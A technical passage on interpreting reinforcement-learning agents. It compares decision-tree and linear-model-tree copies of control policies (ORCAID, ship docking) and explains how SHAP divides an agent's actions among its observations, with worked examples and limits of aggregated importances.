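The tree matches its agent's return on Swimmer and comes close on the lander, but it gets 56% of the agent's return on the half-cheetah and 46% on the walker. The walker tree's return also varies a lot between episodes, as one would expect if the walker falls in some and not in others. But falls can't explain all of the lost return, because the half-cheetah's tree loses nearly as much even though a fall doesn't end its episode.

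Ringer and Tokic write that the limit on leaves is "probably" the reason for both losses, but they did not fit larger trees to check. The half-cheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted, with nearly five times as many leaves, kept 96% of its agent's return. This seems to support the explanation, but that agent was less than half as good as Ringer and Tokic's, and the 1,024-leaf tree earned a higher return than the larger tree. The share of return a tree keeps depends on how demanding the agent's behaviour is as well as on the number of leaves, and a faster gait may leave less room for error.

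The size of a tree before pruning is also a poor guide to the size it needs. Ringer and Tokic found that trees kept growing when allowed to, even on CartPole, where a much smaller tree would have done. Their best pruning method runs the tree, counts how often each node comes into use, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each batch it runs the tree again and undoes the change if the return has dropped too far. On LunarLanderContinuous, a selection of the resulting trees looks like this:

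| Leaves | Return | Share of the agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 126. Its average return is above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task, and 32 leaves is within the more generous of the limits researchers set for a readable tree. Returns vary so much between episodes that small differences between the rows mean little, but a tree clearly doesn't need a thousand leaves to land the craft. The pruned tree is less useful for learning how the agent itself lands, because pruning checks the return after every cut but not whether the tree still acts like the agent.

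Small trees with fixed actions work well or fairly well on Swimmer and the lander, two of the tasks that Engelhardt and colleagues call complex. On the half-cheetah and the walker, no small tree in these experiments achieves a return close to the agent's.

### Observations or actions?

In Ringer and Tokic's table, the tasks with the most features also have the most torques, so the table can't show which of the two makes trees fail. To find out, Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison used the properties of each task to predict how long the best copies take to compute one action and how large they are when written as programs. The number of features was by far the best predictor of time, with an importance of 81 compared with 1.4 for the number of actions. For size, the figures were 36 and 2.

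This suggests that observations matter much more than actions, but it is a weak test for continuous control. The researchers counted the available actions in discrete tasks and the action dimensions in continuous ones, so Pong's six buttons and the walker's six torques both count as six. The number of features ranged from 2 to 452, while the number of actions ranged only from 1 to 18. The copies also included linear formulas and small neural networks, which get longer with every added feature regardless of the task's difficulty.

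A case with discrete actions is more informative. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to copy a team of five simulated drones that have to reach three targets on a 20-by-20 grid without colliding. Each drone has only five actions: stay, or move one cell up, down, left or right. The trees could use 50 features that describe positions, messages between drones and the progress of the task.

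With a depth of 15, the tree for each drone had about 1,801 leaves and picked the same action as the network in 97.9% of test states. Increasing the depth to 20 added about 2,400 leaves per tree, for a total of about 4,201, but raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points, to 98.3%. The drones have only a few discrete actions, so the actions can't explain the trees' size. It most likely comes from how many features the right move depends on and from requiring the tree to match the network closely.

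Farooq and Iqbal needed that fidelity because they used the trees to estimate the risk of collisions, and a tree that often disagrees with the network would give the wrong risk. Even at 97.9% fidelity, their worst-case bound guarantees nothing, because it adds the 2.1% error rate once for every step of an episode. Over 200 steps that adds 4.2 to the probability of a collision, which can't exceed 1. But when they ran the networks directly, the collision rate was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% they had computed from the trees.

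They did not expect anyone to read 1,801 leaves. For a human audit, they propose tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely and extracting a subtree of 8 to 15 nodes. An auditor can read a subtree that small, but it shows only how a drone behaves when it is about to hit another one.

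## Trees with slanted splits and linear formulas in the leaves

The trees that lost about half the return on the half-cheetah and walker tasks used only one feature in each split and output a fixed action from each leaf, and perhaps only trees of this kind fail.

Oblique splits and linear formulas in the leaves both make a tree more flexible. An oblique split replaces a staircase of axis-aligned cuts with a single diagonal one. A linear model tree has a linear formula in each leaf, so the action can change smoothly with the features inside a leaf. ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, uses both.

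### How ORCAID builds its rules

ORCAID first runs the agent and records the states it visits. To stop the most common states from dominating the data, it groups similar states into clusters and keeps only the centre of each. It then picks centres at random, adds some noise to their features, and computes the agent's action in each resulting state. It used 4 clusters and 1,000 noisy states for Mountain Car, and 6,000 clusters and 40,000 noisy states for the half-cheetah.

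The next step is to find a slanted split. CART can try every threshold on every feature, but there are too many weighted sums of features to try them all, so ORCAID generates candidates from the data. It draws many random sets of states, each with as many states as there are features, which is enough to fix a flat boundary. With two features, for example, the boundary is the line through two states. ORCAID scores each boundary by fitting a linear formula for every action dimension on both sides and measuring the remaining error. If the best boundary still leaves too much error, an evolutionary search varies its weights and keeps the changes that reduce the error.

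With this scoring, ORCAID tries to group states so that one formula per action dimension predicts the actions in each group, even if they vary widely, whereas CART tries to group states with similar actions.

Splitting stops when the formulas in a region are accurate enough, the region contains too few states, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. ORCAID then drops features that hardly affect a formula's accuracy. Next, it merges neighbouring leaves if a shared formula fits them nearly as well as separate ones, and simplifies the conditions that define the merged regions. The result is a list of rules, which a DAgger loop refines by adding training states only where the rules' action is far from the agent's.

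For one Mountain Car agent, ORCAID reduced the whole policy to two rules. They use the car's position x and speed v, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and three tests that compare these features with thresholds:

- If any of the three tests holds, force = 0.8x + 0.4.
- If none of them holds, force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The rules earn the same return as the agent and are easy to summarise. The first formula always gives a positive number, between 0.4 and 1.2, and the second always gives a negative one, between −1.4 and −0.3. So the car pushes right in the region the three tests define and left everywhere else.

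Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give this model a size of 16. They count the weights in the tests (5), the numbers in the two formulas (2 and 3), and each use of a test in a rule (3 and 3).

### Results on nine tasks

The researchers trained three agents for each of nine tasks and used each method to make three copies of every agent. They compared ORCAID with ordinary CART trees and two older rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit. All the methods used DAgger. Cubist uses linear formulas like ORCAID's, but its conditions test one feature at a time, and it builds a separate set of rules for each action dimension. RuleFit builds a single linear formula for each action dimension and adds simple rules to it as extra terms.

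The table gives each copy's share of the agent's return, with the size of the copy in brackets.

| Task | Action dimensions | ORCAID | Plain tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1 | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
| Pendulum | 1 | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1 | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 1 | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
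| Lunar Lander | 2 | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Reacher | 2 | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 2 | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 3 | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

ORCAID's clearest success is on Hopper, where it kept 89% of the agent's return and the plain tree kept 17%. Even an ORCAID model with a single split and a size of about 50 kept 72%. A nearly linear policy can therefore earn most of the agent's return on Hopper, so the plain tree's failure there is weak evidence that the agent is complicated. On Swimmer, the plain tree did slightly better than ORCAID but was 38 times as large.

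The half-cheetah result is less certain because the paper's summary gives 78%, while a more detailed table gives 84% for a model of the same depth and size. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 56% that Ringer and Tokic's tree kept, because the agents differ. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained theirs for only 250,000 steps, and a less polished gait may be easier to copy.

Comparing ORCAID with Cubist, which has linear formulas but no slanted splits, helps separate the effects of ORCAID's two changes. Cubist's return is close to ORCAID's or better on every task except Inverted Double Pendulum, but Cubist's model is always larger, and about 45 times as large on Swimmer. This suggests that the formulas recover most of the lost return and that the slanted splits mainly make the model smaller.

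Slanted splits also helped without the formulas in a test on two tasks. When the researchers replaced the formulas with a fixed action in each region, the depth-2 Swimmer model fell only from 90% to 83%, and the depth-3 Pendulum model fell from 92% to 78%. They did not repeat the test on Hopper or the half-cheetah, where it would have been more informative. For Swimmer, the DAgger loop mattered more than the formulas, since the same model kept only 72% without the loop.

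### One action can be enough to defeat a plain tree

In Inverted Double Pendulum, a cart has to balance two poles hinged end to end. The only action is the force on the cart, and the current version of the task has nine features, so the agent would be simple by Engelhardt and colleagues' standard. The plain tree still kept only 5% of the agent's return, and raising the maximum depth from 4 to 20 made no difference.

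The tree's actions had a mean squared error of 0.042, lower than the 0.058 of the plain tree on Swimmer, where actions also range from −1 to 1. The Swimmer tree still kept 95% of its agent's return. Small errors soon make two stacked poles fall over, but a swimmer that pushes a little too hard still moves forward.

Average error doesn't correctly rank even the successful copies. ORCAID and Cubist had the same error on this task, 0.012, but ORCAID matched the agent while Cubist kept 69% of the agent's performance, with large differences between runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say this is because small deviations strongly affect the poles' stability. A task can therefore be hard for trees because small errors have large effects, whether or not it has many actions.

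### The plain trees could have been better

On LunarLanderContinuous, Ringer and Tokic's plain tree kept 90% of its agent's return, while the one in ORCAID's comparison kept 39%. One reason may be that Ringer and Tokic allowed more leaves, up to 1,024. ORCAID doesn't state how many leaves its trees had, but its measure of size gives an upper limit. For a plain tree, size is the number of leaves times the number of features, plus the sum of the leaves' depths. With eight features, a size of 4,099 means at most about 256 leaves.

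That can't be the whole explanation, since one of Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees kept 78% with only 32 leaves. The training data probably matter more. All the methods in the ORCAID paper were given the same kind of sample, which for the lander was 5,000 states scattered around 30 cluster centres. The noise had a standard deviation of 15% of each feature's range, so many of these states were some distance from any in a real landing. A linear formula can summarise such scattered states with a few weights, but a plain tree has to divide them into boxes. The plain tree's error on new states was nearly twice its error on the training data (0.102 against 0.054), and neither its return nor its error on new states improved beyond depth 10. More or better-placed data might have helped it.

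Ringer and Tokic also checked the return after every round of pruning, so their small trees are the ones that happened to fly well. A percentage of return is a harsh measure on this task because crashes can make the return negative. For example, a plain depth-2 tree in ORCAID's comparison scored −130%.

The same doubt applies to Hopper, where Cichocki's plain trees with 1,000 leaves kept about 80% of the agent's return, far more than the 17% in ORCAID's comparison. That comparison therefore exaggerates how badly plain trees perform, but it is still good evidence that trees with slanted splits and linear formulas reach a given return with a much smaller model.

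### Can a person follow a weighted sum?

Two rules for Mountain Car are readable because there are only two features and the formulas never change sign. Swimmer is a harder test. One of ORCAID's models for it has a single split, on a weighted sum of five features, which creates two regions with two torque formulas each. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the first region as the power stroke, when the body is folded, and the second as the recovery stroke, when it is extended. They say the torques are positive in the first region and negative in the second.

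The formula for the first torque in the recovery stroke is

torque = 0.3 × body angle − 0.8 × first joint angle + second joint angle − 0.6 × tip speed + 0.4.

ORCAID rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1. With every feature at 0.5, the swimmer is in the recovery region and the formula gives +0.35 rather than a negative value. The interpretation may still hold in the states the swimmer usually visits, but a reader can't confirm it from the weights alone. Even with only one split, the reader has to calculate the torque from realistic feature values to find its sign.

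On the half-cheetah, working out one action from the tree with slanted splits can take six weighted sums to find the region and six more to get the torques, with up to 17 features in each sum. With the plain tree, a reader makes at most 20 comparisons and then reads off six torques. The plain tree copies the agent much less accurately, but its individual decisions are easier to follow.

The table's sizes don't show this because they count every feature at every leaf of a plain tree, although each split uses only one feature and a fixed leaf uses none. The half-cheetah's plain tree has at most about 240 leaves. Storing its splits and torques takes about 1,900 numbers, compared with ORCAID's 3,215 and the 6,032 the table lists for the plain tree. ORCAID's models are still smaller by this count than the plain trees on Hopper, Swimmer and Inverted Double Pendulum.

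Lopez-Miguel and colleagues evaluated readability with six language models and no human readers. The language models received a description of each task and the text of two copies, without their returns. They rated both copies from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and then chose the more explainable one. All six chose ORCAID over the plain tree on seven of the nine tasks. On Hopper and the half-cheetah they split evenly, and the plain tree had the higher average rating, at 2.8 to 2.6 on Hopper and 3.0 to 2.6 on the half-cheetah. These two tasks have the most action dimensions, and a readable alternative to the plain tree would be most useful there.

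The ratings also changed with the comparison. ORCAID's half-cheetah rules averaged 2.6 when the language models compared them with a plain tree and 3.5 when they compared them with Cubist's rules. Several questions were directly about the number of regions or parameters, so a smaller model was likely to score well whether or not a person would understand it. The researchers leave a survey of people to future work.

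Rules can be useful even if nobody fully understands them. The researchers also took individual rules, mirrored their conditions (for example, by swapping a joint's left and right), and let the mirrored rules override the agent. On Hopper, rules from one-question models improved the agent in up to 67% of runs, by as much as 5.8%. But these improvements came from a random search, and mirrored rules from plain trees improved the agent by up to 9.1%.

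### A ship that docks itself

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) uses these trees to copy an agent that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, starting up to 400 metres from the quay. The agent receives nine features: the ship's position and heading relative to the berth (three), its velocities (three), the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle (two), and whether the ship has hit something (one). It sets the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the back and the force of a sideways thruster at the front, for a total of five outputs.

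Their tree splits on one feature at a time and has five linear formulas in each leaf, one per action dimension. The researchers avoided slanted splits because they would be harder to understand and slower to find. The tree had 681 leaves at depths from 5 to 15. On average, its outputs differed from the agent's by 8% to 9% of each output's range. When the tree steered the ship, it crashed in about 3% more episodes than the agent.

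In a follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021), Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues had the algorithm split first on position and heading, then on the obstacle, then on the velocities. This ordering, which roughly matches how a ship's guidance system works, made the trees smaller and more accurate. Average errors were 1.3% to 2.2% for a tree with 312 leaves and 1.8% to 2.7% for one with 100 leaves, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for a tree with 467 leaves built without the ordering. But these errors are for states on the agent's own routes, and the agent still docked better than the trees did when they steered.

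Pruning can also improve a linear model tree. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested trees that copy an agent's Q-values. Pruning the trees after they had grown brought their estimates closer to the agent's.

Even the 100-leaf docking tree has up to 4,500 numbers in its formulas (100 leaves, five formulas per leaf, and nine numbers per formula once the collision feature is left out). Gjærum and colleagues say all their trees are too large for a person to grasp as a whole. They run the tree alongside the agent to calculate how much each feature contributes to each action, rather than asking anyone to read it.

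The calculation uses only the formula in the current leaf. It multiplies each feature's value by its weight, then divides each product by the sum of the absolute values of all the products. Suppose a force is 10 × distance − 4 × speed plus a constant, with a distance of 3 and a speed of 2.5. The products are 30 and −10, so distance gets a share of 75% and speed −25%. The ship makes at most 15 comparisons to reach a leaf and then evaluates five short formulas, which is fast enough to do at every step. Building a tree with 50 leaves took about two minutes with the ordering and nearly three without it.

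This shortcut leaves out the splits that led to the leaf, although they help determine the action. If a leaf's formula is a constant, no feature gets any credit. The shares can also jump when the ship's state moves from one leaf to another. Separate shares for a thruster's force and angle are hard to interpret because the angle has no effect when the force is zero.

Another problem with multiplying weights by values is that a feature whose value is zero gets no credit, however large its weight. Once the ship reaches the berth, its distance from the berth is close to zero, and the tree gives most of the credit to the nearby obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because the obstacle features are still changing while the position barely moves. But position would get little credit there anyway, because its value is near zero. SHAP avoids this particular problem by comparing the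 agent's action with its average action rather than measuring each feature from zero.

### Trees, SHAP and LIME on a moving ship

In the first docking paper, Gjærum and colleagues argue for the tree over SHAP and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around one state at a time. They say SHAP can be too slow to compute while a ship is moving, and LIME explains only individual actions. Both methods also change the features and measure how the agent's action changes, which can create situations that no real ship would encounter. They add that SHAP treats the features as independent, although a robot's features often depend on each other.

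These are reasonable arguments, but neither docking paper compares the speed of the three methods or measures how closely their explanations agree. One encouraging result comes from a different agent, which steers a vehicle along a path. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), a master's thesis, reports that the contributions from a linear model tree "appear comparable" to SHAP's. If the two usually agree, explaining every step would take less computation with the tree, though the explanations would only be useful where the tree copies the agent accurately.

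SHAP and LIME can show which features matter to an agent, but a tree can also replace the agent as the controller. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, wanted to use a trained agent to choose a car's gears, but the industry's software safety standard makes no provision for machine learning. They copied the agent into a plain decision tree and converted that into a look-up table, which engineers already know how to test. A plain tree was a natural choice because the problem had three features and a short list of gears.

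The trees built by Gjærum and colleagues don't yet dock the ship well enough to replace the agent. If they did, replacing it would also mean the contributions describe the controller that is actually steering, so differences between the tree and the agent would no longer be a concern.

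## How SHAP divides an action among the observations, and how the results are aggregated

Gjærum and colleagues needed a decision tree to calculate how much each feature contributed to the thruster commands, but SHAP can calculate this directly from the agent. It replaces features, measures how the agent's output changes, and uses a rule from game theory to turn those changes into one number per feature.

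### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group of cooperating players according to what each of them adds. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time. Whatever the order, the party that joins second creates the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much power as the others.

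A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players can join. As a formula, the value for player j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out j. Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is what the players in S earn together. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the players in S join before j, and the second is what j adds to their earnings by joining.

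Shapley values are the only way of dividing the earnings that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what all the players earn together, minus what an empty coalition earns.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of the player's shares in the two games.

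An equal split satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but breaks nullity because it gives a share to players who add nothing. Shapley listed only three axioms, since his version of efficiency already implies nullity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his version applies to any group that earns the full total whether or not the other players join. Adding a useless player to such a group doesn't change the total, so that player's share must be zero.

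The axioms determine the shares once every coalition has a value. Voting rules set these values in a parliament, but for an agent, someone first has to define the value of each coalition of features.

### From players to features

Engelhardt and colleagues treat the features as players and the value of one action dimension as the payout. A coalition is a set of features whose real values the agent receives. The network can't run with missing inputs, so the other features take values from the background data, a sample of observations. The coalition's payout is the average action over these replacements, so the SHAP values depend on the sample as well as the agent.

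Take an agent with three features and two action dimensions:

a1 = 0.6x1 − 0.2x2

a2 = 5x2 + x3

The agent visits only two states, A = (1, 2, −1) and B = (−1, −2, 1), which also serve as the background data. The actions a1 and a2 are 0.2 and 9 in state A, and −0.2 and −9 in state B. Each action averages 0 over these two states, so in state A SHAP divides the full 0.2 and the full 9 among the three features.

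The table shows the payouts for a1 in state A. It leaves out x3, which has no effect on a1.

| Features present | a1 with replacements from A | a1 with replacements from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

x1 raises the average by 0.6 whether it joins first (from 0 to 0.6) or after x2 (from −0.4 to 0.2). By the same reasoning, x2 always lowers the average by 0.4. The SHAP values for a1 are therefore 0.6, −0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.2. For a2 they are 0, 10 and −1, which sum to 9.

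*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, shows that for a linear policy like this one, a feature's SHAP value can be calculated directly as its weight times the difference of its value minus its average, provided the features are independent or SHAP treats them as if they were. A feature at its average therefore gets no credit, however large its weight, so a SHAP value of zero in one state doesn't show that the agent ignores the feature.

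The order of joining matters when features interact. One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it joins first but −3 if it joins after cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Cough also gets 1. The two values sum to the patient's score of 2, but a reader can't tell from them that each symptom raises the score on its own and lowers it when the other is present.

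Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and in another, where three men share one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with two rival methods. This is some evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people consider fair, but each puzzle had only two or three inputs and a rule simple enough to state in one sentence, and the study didn't test whether anyone can understand a walking robot from its SHAP values.

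Each action dimension has its own set of SHAP values. For the walker, that means 17 × 6 = 102 values at every step, or 102,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

### KernelSHAP

Exact calculation soon requires too much computation because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. The walker's 17 features form 131,072 coalitions, and the ant's 27 form about 134 million. The network has to run on many replacement values for each coalition. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation.

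Engelhardt and colleagues use KernelSHAP, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee introduced. To explain one action dimension in one state, it works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions. Write each as a list of ones and zeros, one per feature, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.
2. Turn each list into inputs for the network. Present features keep their real values, and absent ones take values from the background data.
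3. Run the network on these inputs and record the average action for each coalition.
4. Give each coalition a weight that depends on how many features it contains.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the action from the ones and zeros, so that coalitions with larger weights count for more. The coefficient of each feature is its SHAP value.

The weight of a coalition with k of the n features is

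(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights are largest for coalitions that contain very few features or nearly all of them. For the walker, a coalition with one feature counts 6,435 times as much as a coalition with eight. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the formula to match the agent's average action and its actual action exactly.

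Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values with these weights and every coalition included; they are estimates when only a sample of coalitions is used. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than direct sampling of coalitions to reach similar accuracy in tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of its 100 features.

For a1 in state A, the fitted formula is 0.6z1 − 0.4z2, where z1 and z2 are each 1 if their feature is present and 0 if absent. It reproduces every row of the table above. For the sickness score, the formula is the number of symptoms present. It correctly gives 2 when both are present, but it gives 1 for fever alone, when the true score is 5.

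KernelSHAP fits its own small surrogate model in each state. This surrogate always matches the agent's action in that state, but it can be far off when some features are absent. The individual shares can therefore add up to the correct total without describing the agent well.

Running KernelSHAP separately for every state is slow, and the results go out of date if the agent keeps learning. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network to predict the Shapley values of any state. They train it with the same weighted fit, applied across many states. The network's predictions may not add up to the right total, so a final step divides the difference equally among the features. This always corrects the total, even if the network has assigned credit to the wrong features.

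### Explaining something other than the action

With discrete actions, an action's number is a poor choice of payout. Suppose the lander's options are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If half the replacements lead to doing nothing and half to firing the main engine, the average is 1, the number for the left engine. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by explaining the probability that the agent picks a given action. For a continuous action drawn at random around a mean, they explain the mean.

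They also distinguish the agent's behaviour from the return it gets and from an estimate of that return. In their example, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The table gives each feature's Shapley value, which happens to be the same for both features in every case.

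| Payout | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Estimate of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction determines which way the car turns but makes no difference to its return. At the second junction, a car that can't see the sign turns at random and gets 4 points on average, compared with 9 for a car that can. The two features share the 5-point difference. The estimates compare each junction with the average of the two, so at the first junction both features get negative credit for showing that the car is still far away.

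Several researchers have applied SHAP to an agent's value function, its estimate of future return. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour. If an agent and its opponent both play tic-tac-toe perfectly, they always draw, so the agent's estimated return is the same in every state and no square gets any credit for it. But when SHAP is used to explain the return the agent achieves, and the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit because the agent needs them to work out where to block.

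To explain why an agent chose one action rather than another, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, use the difference between the two actions' expected returns as the payout. In one test, the agent moves through a small grid to a goal on the right, and its features are its two coordinates. In the starting cell, moving right has Shapley values of 3.2 for the vertical coordinate and 7.8 for the horizontal one. For an alternative move, they are 3.2 and 5.8. Because Shapley values are linear, one set can be subtracted from the other, which gives 0 and 2. The vertical coordinate contributes equally to both moves, so the whole difference is attributed to the horizontal one.

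The credit each observation gets depends on which alternative is compared with moving right. The other three moves from that cell are all worth 2 points less than moving right, but for one of them the credit is split into −1.1 and 3.1 rather than 0 and 2. Shi and colleagues also compare the best action with the average of the others, which gives one set of values per state and avoids picking an alternative.

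This method would be hard to use on the walker. Shi and colleagues calculate the payouts by relearning the expected returns for each set of features, so 17 features would require 131,072 rounds of training. The results would also partly describe newly trained agents rather than the one that needs explaining. The method compares separate actions, so for Pendulum the researchers had to replace the continuous torque with 11 fixed values. Doing the same for each of the walker's six torques would give about 1.8 million combinations.

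### From single states to the whole policy

To rank features across a policy, researchers average the absolute SHAP values from many states, because positive and negative values can cancel out. In the example, x1 gets 0.6 for a1 in state A and −0.6 in state B, which average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the signed values always average to zero over the states an agent visits if SHAP draws absent features from states consistent with the features that are present.

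Engelhardt and colleagues extend this average to several action dimensions. They divide each action's average by the standard deviation of that action, then average over the actions:

Iⱼ = (1/K) Σₐ (1/σₐ) × (1/N) Σₛ |φⱼₐₛ|.

Here Iⱼ is the aggregated SHAP importance of feature j, φⱼₐₛ is its SHAP value for action a in state s, K is the number of action dimensions, N is the number of states, and σₐ is the standard deviation of action a. The experiments used N = 1,000 states drawn at random from ten episodes.

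In the example, the standard deviations are 0.2 for a1 and 9 for a2.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value for a1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Divided by 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average absolute SHAP value for a2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Divided by 9 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Importance | 1.50 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Importance without the division | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

Without the division, x3 ranks above x1 only because a2 takes larger values than a1. Changing the units of a2 could change the ranking even though the agent behaved the same way. With the division, the ranking no longer depends on the units, and x1 ranks above x3.

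Dividing by the standard deviation gives every action dimension equal weight, so a joint that barely moves counts as much as one that moves a lot. If an action never changes, its standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Qian and colleagues found a Ms. Pac-Man agent that always took the same action, and its SHAP values were negligible because the action never differed from its average.

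The standard deviation also depends on whether the features reinforce or oppose each other. In states A and B, x1 and x2 push a1 in opposite directions, so a1 varies little and x1's score for it is 3. If the agent visited (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) instead, its formula would be the same and the SHAP values for a1 would still have sizes of 0.6 and 0.4, but a1 would swing between 1 and −1, and x1's score would fall to 0.6.

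### What an average leaves out

The importances of x1 and x2 are nearly equal, at 1.50 and 1.56, but the two features affect the actions differently. x1 affects only a1, while x2 counteracts x1's effect on a1 and almost completely determines a2. Engelhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swimmer, where the sideways speed of the tip has the largest effect on one joint's torque and very little effect on the other's.

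The average also hides the direction of an effect. An agent with the formulas −0.6x1 + 0.2x2 and −5x2 − x3 does the exact opposite of the one in the example but has the same importances. A bar chart can therefore look the same for an agent that leans into a fall and one that corrects it. It also doesn't show whether a feature matters a little at every step or a lot during a few.

A decision tree shows thresholds and actions, which a bar chart leaves out. Qian and colleagues drew bar charts of 16 features for their Ms. Pac-Man agents and also copied the agents into trees. In one state, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow the other branch to see what the tree would do if feature 13 were lower. In this case neither explanation is easy to relate to the game, because an image-processing network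 produced the 16 features and nobody has given them meanings.

An aggregated SHAP chart for the walker always has 17 bars, however complicated the policy is, while a tree's size at least gives the reader some sign of that complexity. This weakens the comparison behind the argument for SHAP. Aggregated SHAP values stay readable with many features and torques because they show much less than a tree does. They measure only how strongly each feature affects the actions on average, which isn't enough to tell whether a feature matters for the return.

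Plotting a feature's SHAP value against the feature itself recovers some of the detail, showing the direction of the effect and where it gets stronger or weaker. But a full set needs one plot for every pair of feature and action dimension, which means 16 plots for Swimmer, 102 for the walker and 216 for the ant. With that many plots, the SHAP explanation also becomes too much for a reader to take in.

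### Why a SHAP value can jump when nothing has changed

Another way to keep the detail is to plot each feature's SHAP value as a curve over an episode, which Saulières describes as common. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for about 70 steps of Swimmer, or roughly two full strokes. Their chart shows the two torques at the top and 16 SHAP curves below, one for each combination of the eight features and two torques.

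The sideways speed of the tip contributes a lot to one of the torques. Its SHAP value for this torque is strongly positive until about step 10, when it drops to strongly negative. Around step 25 it rises sharply again. These jumps don't necessarily mean that the feature's importance changed suddenly.

Engelhardt and colleagues explain why this is wrong. The torque itself jumps when the swimmer reverses its stroke. The SHAP values must add up to the difference between the torque and its average, so they have to jump with it, and a feature that contributes much of the torque will usually account for much of the jump. A large jump in a feature's SHAP value therefore means that the feature pushes the torque strongly in whichever direction the torque is going.

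The same thing happens in the example if state B follows state A. The action a2 drops from 9 to −9, and the SHAP value of x2 drops from 10 to −10. The size of x2's contribution is unchanged, and its weight in the formula is still 5. If x2 passed through 0 in between, its SHAP value would briefly be zero, although the agent would still be using x2 in the same way.

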